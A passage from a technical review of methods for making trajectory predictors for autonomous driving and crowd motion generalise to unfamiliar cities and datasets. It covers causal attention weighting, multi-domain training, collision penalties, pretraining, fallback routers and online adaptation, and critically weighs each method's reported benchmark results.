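Three neighbours with scores of 2, 0 and −2 get weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 in the first set, and the same weights in reverse order in the second. The first set produces a summary of the supposedly causal neighbours, and the second a summary of the rest. The final prediction uses only the first summary.

During training, the software also changes the average and spread of the second summary at random, within the range of variation found in the current batch of scenes. It calculates a loss $L_i$ for each random change and minimises

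$$L + \lambda\, \text{Var}_i(L_i)$$

where $L$ is the ordinary prediction loss and $\lambda$ sets the balance. If the random changes affect the predictions, the losses vary and the second term grows, so training pushes the model to stop depending on the second summary.

The weakness of this design is that it relies on the model's own attention to identify causal neighbours. If the attention wrongly gives a parked van a high score, the van is included in the first summary, which the random changes don't affect. Both sets of weights also come from a softmax, so having many neighbours can still dilute the weight of the one relevant car.

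Pourkeshavarz and colleagues trained CaDeT on three cities of Argoverse 2 and tested it on the other three. Its minFDE was 1.18 m, 27% lower than Forecast-MAE's 1.61 m, but two results make this lead doubtful. CaDeT's minADE was lower in the unseen cities (0.638 m) than when it trained and tested on all six (0.713 m), which would mean it did better on unfamiliar streets despite training on fewer cities. The paper also gives Forecast-MAE's minADE on all six cities as 0.837 m in this comparison but 0.712 m elsewhere, apparently for the same data, while CaDeT's two corresponding values nearly agree (0.713 and 0.701 m). Forecast-MAE may therefore have been poorly trained for the city test.

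CaDeT also did better on the deletion test from *CausalAgents*, where deleting the non-causal agents changed its minADE by 8%, compared with 20% for MTR. Jost and colleagues later measured only 12.7% for MTR over five training runs, so the true difference may be smaller. The comparison also doesn't test deleting causal agents, so CaDeT's lower sensitivity could just mean that it responds weakly to all traffic.

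On ordinary Argoverse 2 validation scenes, adding the two sets of weights lowered minFDE from 1.57 to 1.48 m, and adding the random changes lowered it to 1.22 m. Most of the gain came from the random changes, which may help partly by reducing overfitting in general, as added noise often does, whether or not the model has found the right causes.

He, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OOD Generalization of Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Based on Causal Model*, state more explicitly what they expect to stay constant. In their framework, CMVTP, social interaction and driving style carry over to new places, while road geometry changes. They attach a second branch to an existing predictor and train it to extract the stable features. The original predictor then minimises

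$$(1 - w)\lVert Y_o - Y \rVert^2 + w\lVert Y_o - Y_i \rVert^2 + c\,\lVert h_o - h_i \rVert^2$$

where $Y$ is the true path, $Y_o$ and $Y_i$ are the paths predicted by the original and the stable branch, and $h_o$ and $h_i$ are the branches' internal vectors. With $w = 0.3$ and $c = 0.02$, the true path still has the most influence, but the predictor also learns to agree with the stable branch.

He and colleagues added CMVTP to six predictors and report improvements of up to 12.75% in unseen scenes. For intersections, they trained the models on three groups of recordings from INTERACTION, a dataset collected in several countries, and tested them on a fourth. Average displacement error fell by 5.9 to 7.4% on the training groups but by at most 4.1% on the unseen one, so the gap between seen and unseen error widened for every model relative to its seen error, as in *LongComp*. Final displacement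 error fell by about 5% or slightly less on both.

All four groups of intersections are in the United States, so the test hardly varied driving style. He and colleagues also treat driving style inconsistently, listing it among the stable features and then using it as an example of a feature that varies. The informal driving customs in HetroD suggest that it is safer to assume driving style varies. A predictor trained to treat it as constant could transfer well to a new junction in the same country but badly to one in another country.

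### Learning from several places at once

It is hard to tell stable relations from accidental ones using recordings of a single place. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AdapTraj*, therefore train on several pedestrian datasets at once. One part of their network is shared by all the datasets, and each dataset also has a part of its own. If $H_{\text{inv}}$ and $H_{\text{spec}}$ are the features that the two parts produce, an extra loss

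$$\lVert H_{\text{inv}}^{\top} H_{\text{spec}} \rVert_F^2$$

discourages them from carrying the same information. A new place has no part of its own, so a further network learns to combine the existing ones. To prepare it for this, the software sometimes hides which dataset a training scene came from.

The team trained two predictors, PECNet and LBEBM, on three datasets and tested them on a fourth, holding out each dataset in turn. They also re-ran two earlier causal methods. Counter removes the influence of the surroundings from the prediction, and CausalMotion penalises accidental correlations. The table gives average displacement error in metres, with a separate row for the most crowded dataset, SYI.

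| Predictor and test data | Ordinary training | Counter | CausalMotion | AdapTraj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PECNet, mean of four tests | 0.692 | 1.144 | 2.703 | 0.665 |
| LBEBM, mean of four tests | 0.694 | 1.238 | 2.985 | 0.589 |
| PECNet, SYI | 1.113 | 2.367 | 6.138 | 1.067 |
| LBEBM, SYI | 1.319 | 2.464 | 6.691 | 1.026 |

SYI scenes average 35 people, compared with 8 to 18 in the other datasets, so testing on SYI is partly a test of generalisation to denser crowds. AdapTraj cut LBEBM's error there by 22% and PECNet's by 4%. People in SYI also move several times faster along one axis than in the other datasets, so the effect of crowding can't be separated from the effect of speed.

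Both earlier methods, Counter and CausalMotion, did much worse than ordinary training. For Counter this is plausible, because people react to their neighbours and a model that discards this influence loses useful information. The CausalMotion results look more like a technical fault. When it was used with PECNet, the average error over the whole path (2.70 m) was more than twice the error at the endpoint (1.23 m), although errors normally grow with time. These re-runs are evidence that the two methods don't transfer easily to new predictors and data, but they are weaker evidence against the ideas behind them.

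Much of the benefit came from the additional datasets. On recordings from a university campus, ordinary PECNet had an error of 1.203 m after training on one other dataset and 0.948 m after training on three, a fall of 21%. AdapTraj lowered this by a further 4%, to 0.911 m. However, adding only a second dataset, of indoor recordings, raised ordinary PECNet's error from 1.203 to 1.240 m, while AdapTraj's fell from 1.121 to 1.072 m. A developer with recordings from several cities should therefore first train an unmodified predictor on all of them and use it as the baseline for methods like AdapTraj.

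### Penalising predicted collisions

Displacement error treats two predictions alike if they are equally far from the truth, even if one leads into a parked car and the other into an empty lane. In *SafeShift*, where MTR's predicted paths collided much more often in dangerous scenes, Stoler and colleagues tried to reduce the problem with a loss that discourages collisions. A simple loss of this kind adds

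$$L_{\text{col}} = \sum_j \sum_t \max\left(0,\; r - \lVert \hat{y}_t - o_{j,t} \rVert\right)$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the predicted position at time $t$, $o_{j,t}$ is the recorded position of agent $j$, and $r$ is a safe distance. With $r = 2$ m, a prediction 1.5 m from another agent adds 0.5 to the loss, and one 3 m away adds nothing.

The assumption that people avoid each other is one of the more dependable ones, because it holds in every city. The sum also has more terms that can be positive in a crowded scene, so dense traffic gets more weight in training without any change to the data. This extra weight depends on how close the agents are, so distant parked cars add nothing.

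The model can reduce the collision penalty by predicting that a car stops early. This would lower the collision rate but raise minFDE, so the two measures should be reported together. If two cars are on course to hit each other, a predictor trained to keep paths apart may also give a low probability to the collision, which is the outcome a planner most needs to be warned about. The experimenter can check for this on recorded near misses by testing whether the predicted gap is systematically wider than the true one.

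The penalty may also correct a problem other than the shift. The *SafeShift* results, when pooled earlier, gave little sign that leaving dangerous scenes out of training had raised MTR's overall collision rate. If the penalty lowers collisions by the same percentage on seen and unseen scenes, it has improved the predictor without making it less sensitive to unfamiliar situations.

### Pretraining and unlabelled recordings

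Self-supervised pretraining hides parts of a scene and trains the network to fill them in. Researchers hope that the relations needed for this task, such as how tracks follow lanes, are the same everywhere. The method is attractive in image recognition because it reduces the need for people to label pictures. Trajectory recordings already contain the future motion that serves as the label, so pretraining offers less benefit.

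In *T4P*, Park, Jeong and colleagues trained the same network with and without a loss for reconstructing hidden tracks and lanes, then tested it on datasets it hadn't trained on. In three transfers with a 3-second forecast, the extra loss raised the average minADE from 0.956 to 1.047 m. In three with a 6-second forecast, it lowered the average from 0.965 to 0.946 m. Reconstruction by itself gave no consistent gain, but the network learned it together with forecasting, and a separate pretraining stage might work better.

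*STraj* uses a separate pretraining stage. It creates two versions of each scene by hiding 10% of the agents and lane segments. One version mainly loses distant agents and nearby lanes, and the other mainly loses nearby agents and distant lanes, so neither loses all of its most useful information. The network learns to reconstruct the features of the complete scene. The pretraining scenes come from both cities, but exclude the futures recorded in the test city.

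After pretraining, the network predicts paths for the new city and trains on some of its own predictions. A predicted path becomes a training label if it points in nearly the same direction as one from an earlier pass through the data and the network's confidence is high enough. Another loss makes the network's internal representations of agents with similar paths more alike, whichever city the agents are in. The table shows LaneGCN's single-path minFDE in Pittsburgh after training in Miami.

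| Training | minFDE (m) |
|---|---|
| Miami only | 5.46 |
| With pretraining | 5.30 |
| With pretraining and predicted labels | 4.86 |
| Full method | 4.45 |
| Trained on Pittsburgh with true futures | 3.40 |

Pretraining lowered the error by 3%, and the full method lowered it by 18%. Most of the gain therefore came from adapting the model to scenes from Pittsburgh, which a developer can't do before recording there.

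Zhang and colleagues say they withhold the true futures because trajectories are expensive to annotate. But a company that records tracks automatically in a new city also records the true futures, a few seconds after each history. Training directly on those futures gave an error of 3.40 m, compared with 4.45 m for the full method. Learning from predicted labels makes sense mainly where the tracks are too short or unreliable to supply true ones.

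### Falling back on a simpler predictor

On unfamiliar data, a neural predictor can be less accurate than a constant-velocity model, which assumes that every car keeps its speed and direction. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a router, a second network that chooses between the two in each case.

The router scores every candidate path based on the scene. In training, the neural path and the constant-velocity path are compared with the true path, and the router learns to give the closer one a higher score. The router trains alongside the predictor instead of afterwards, so it also learns from the many bad predictions the predictor makes early on, which a finished model would rarely make on its own training data.

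The table gives minADE and minFDE in metres, using MTR as the neural predictor.

| Training and test data | MTR | Constant velocity | Router | MTR trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, tested on Argoverse | 6.85 / 12.88 | 3.27 / 8.04 | 3.05 / 7.14 | 0.41 / 0.84 |
| Argoverse, tested on Waymo | 5.03 / 9.79 | 6.57 / 16.64 | 4.41 / 8.38 | 0.75 / 1.53 |

The router beat both of its components in both directions. On Argoverse, it cut MTR's minADE by 56%, but the constant-velocity model alone achieved most of that reduction, and the router improved on that model by 7%. On Waymo, where MTR was the better component, the router improved on MTR by 12%.

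Li and colleagues compared this with a common way of detecting unreliable predictions, which is to train three copies of MTR and switch to constant velocity when they disagree. This gave a minADE of 4.19 m on Argoverse and 6.15 m on Waymo, both worse than using the better of MTR and constant velocity throughout.

MTR's errors in this study are suspiciously large. Training on the other dataset multiplied its minADE on Argoverse by 17, whereas Yao and colleagues found increases of less than 100% in six-path minFDE after matching the formats of Waymo and Argoverse 2. Differences in data processing may therefore explain much of the failure. If so, the router may mainly have learned to reject predictions from badly matched input, and the result is weaker evidence that it recognises unfamiliar traffic. A test on a re-split dataset with a single format would show whether data processing is the cause.

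With the fallback, predictions were slightly worse than MTR's own when all the test scenes came from Waymo, like the training scenes, because the router sometimes chose the wrong path.

A constant-velocity model takes no other agents as input, so extra cars don't affect its predictions, but it also can't predict braking. For a car travelling at 10 m/s with a stationary queue 20 m ahead, it predicts a collision within two seconds. A simple car-following rule, which slows the car as the gap closes, would be a better fallback in dense traffic. Li and colleagues' design allows this replacement, though they tested only constant velocity.

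### Learning after deployment

If no change to training is enough, a predictor can keep learning in the new place. T4P, by Park and colleagues, waits until the forecast period has passed, then uses the recorded movement as the correct answer and updates the whole network with both the prediction loss and the reconstruction loss. Each tracked agent also has its own learned vector, which adapts to that agent's habits. Averaged over the same transfers as before, minADE fell from 0.956 to 0.421 m for 3-second forecasts and from 0.965 to 0.774 m for 6-second ones, and the method ran fast enough for data arriving ten times a second. The reconstruction loss was more useful here than in ordinary training. In a transfer from nuScenes to the Lyft dataset, updating every layer gave a minADE of 0.942 m with the prediction loss alone and 0.776 m with both. The first update comes only after a full forecast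 period, so the method cannot help during the first few seconds in an unfamiliar scene. It also changes the network after its safety tests, so a developer would have to show that no sequence of updates can make the predictions dangerous.
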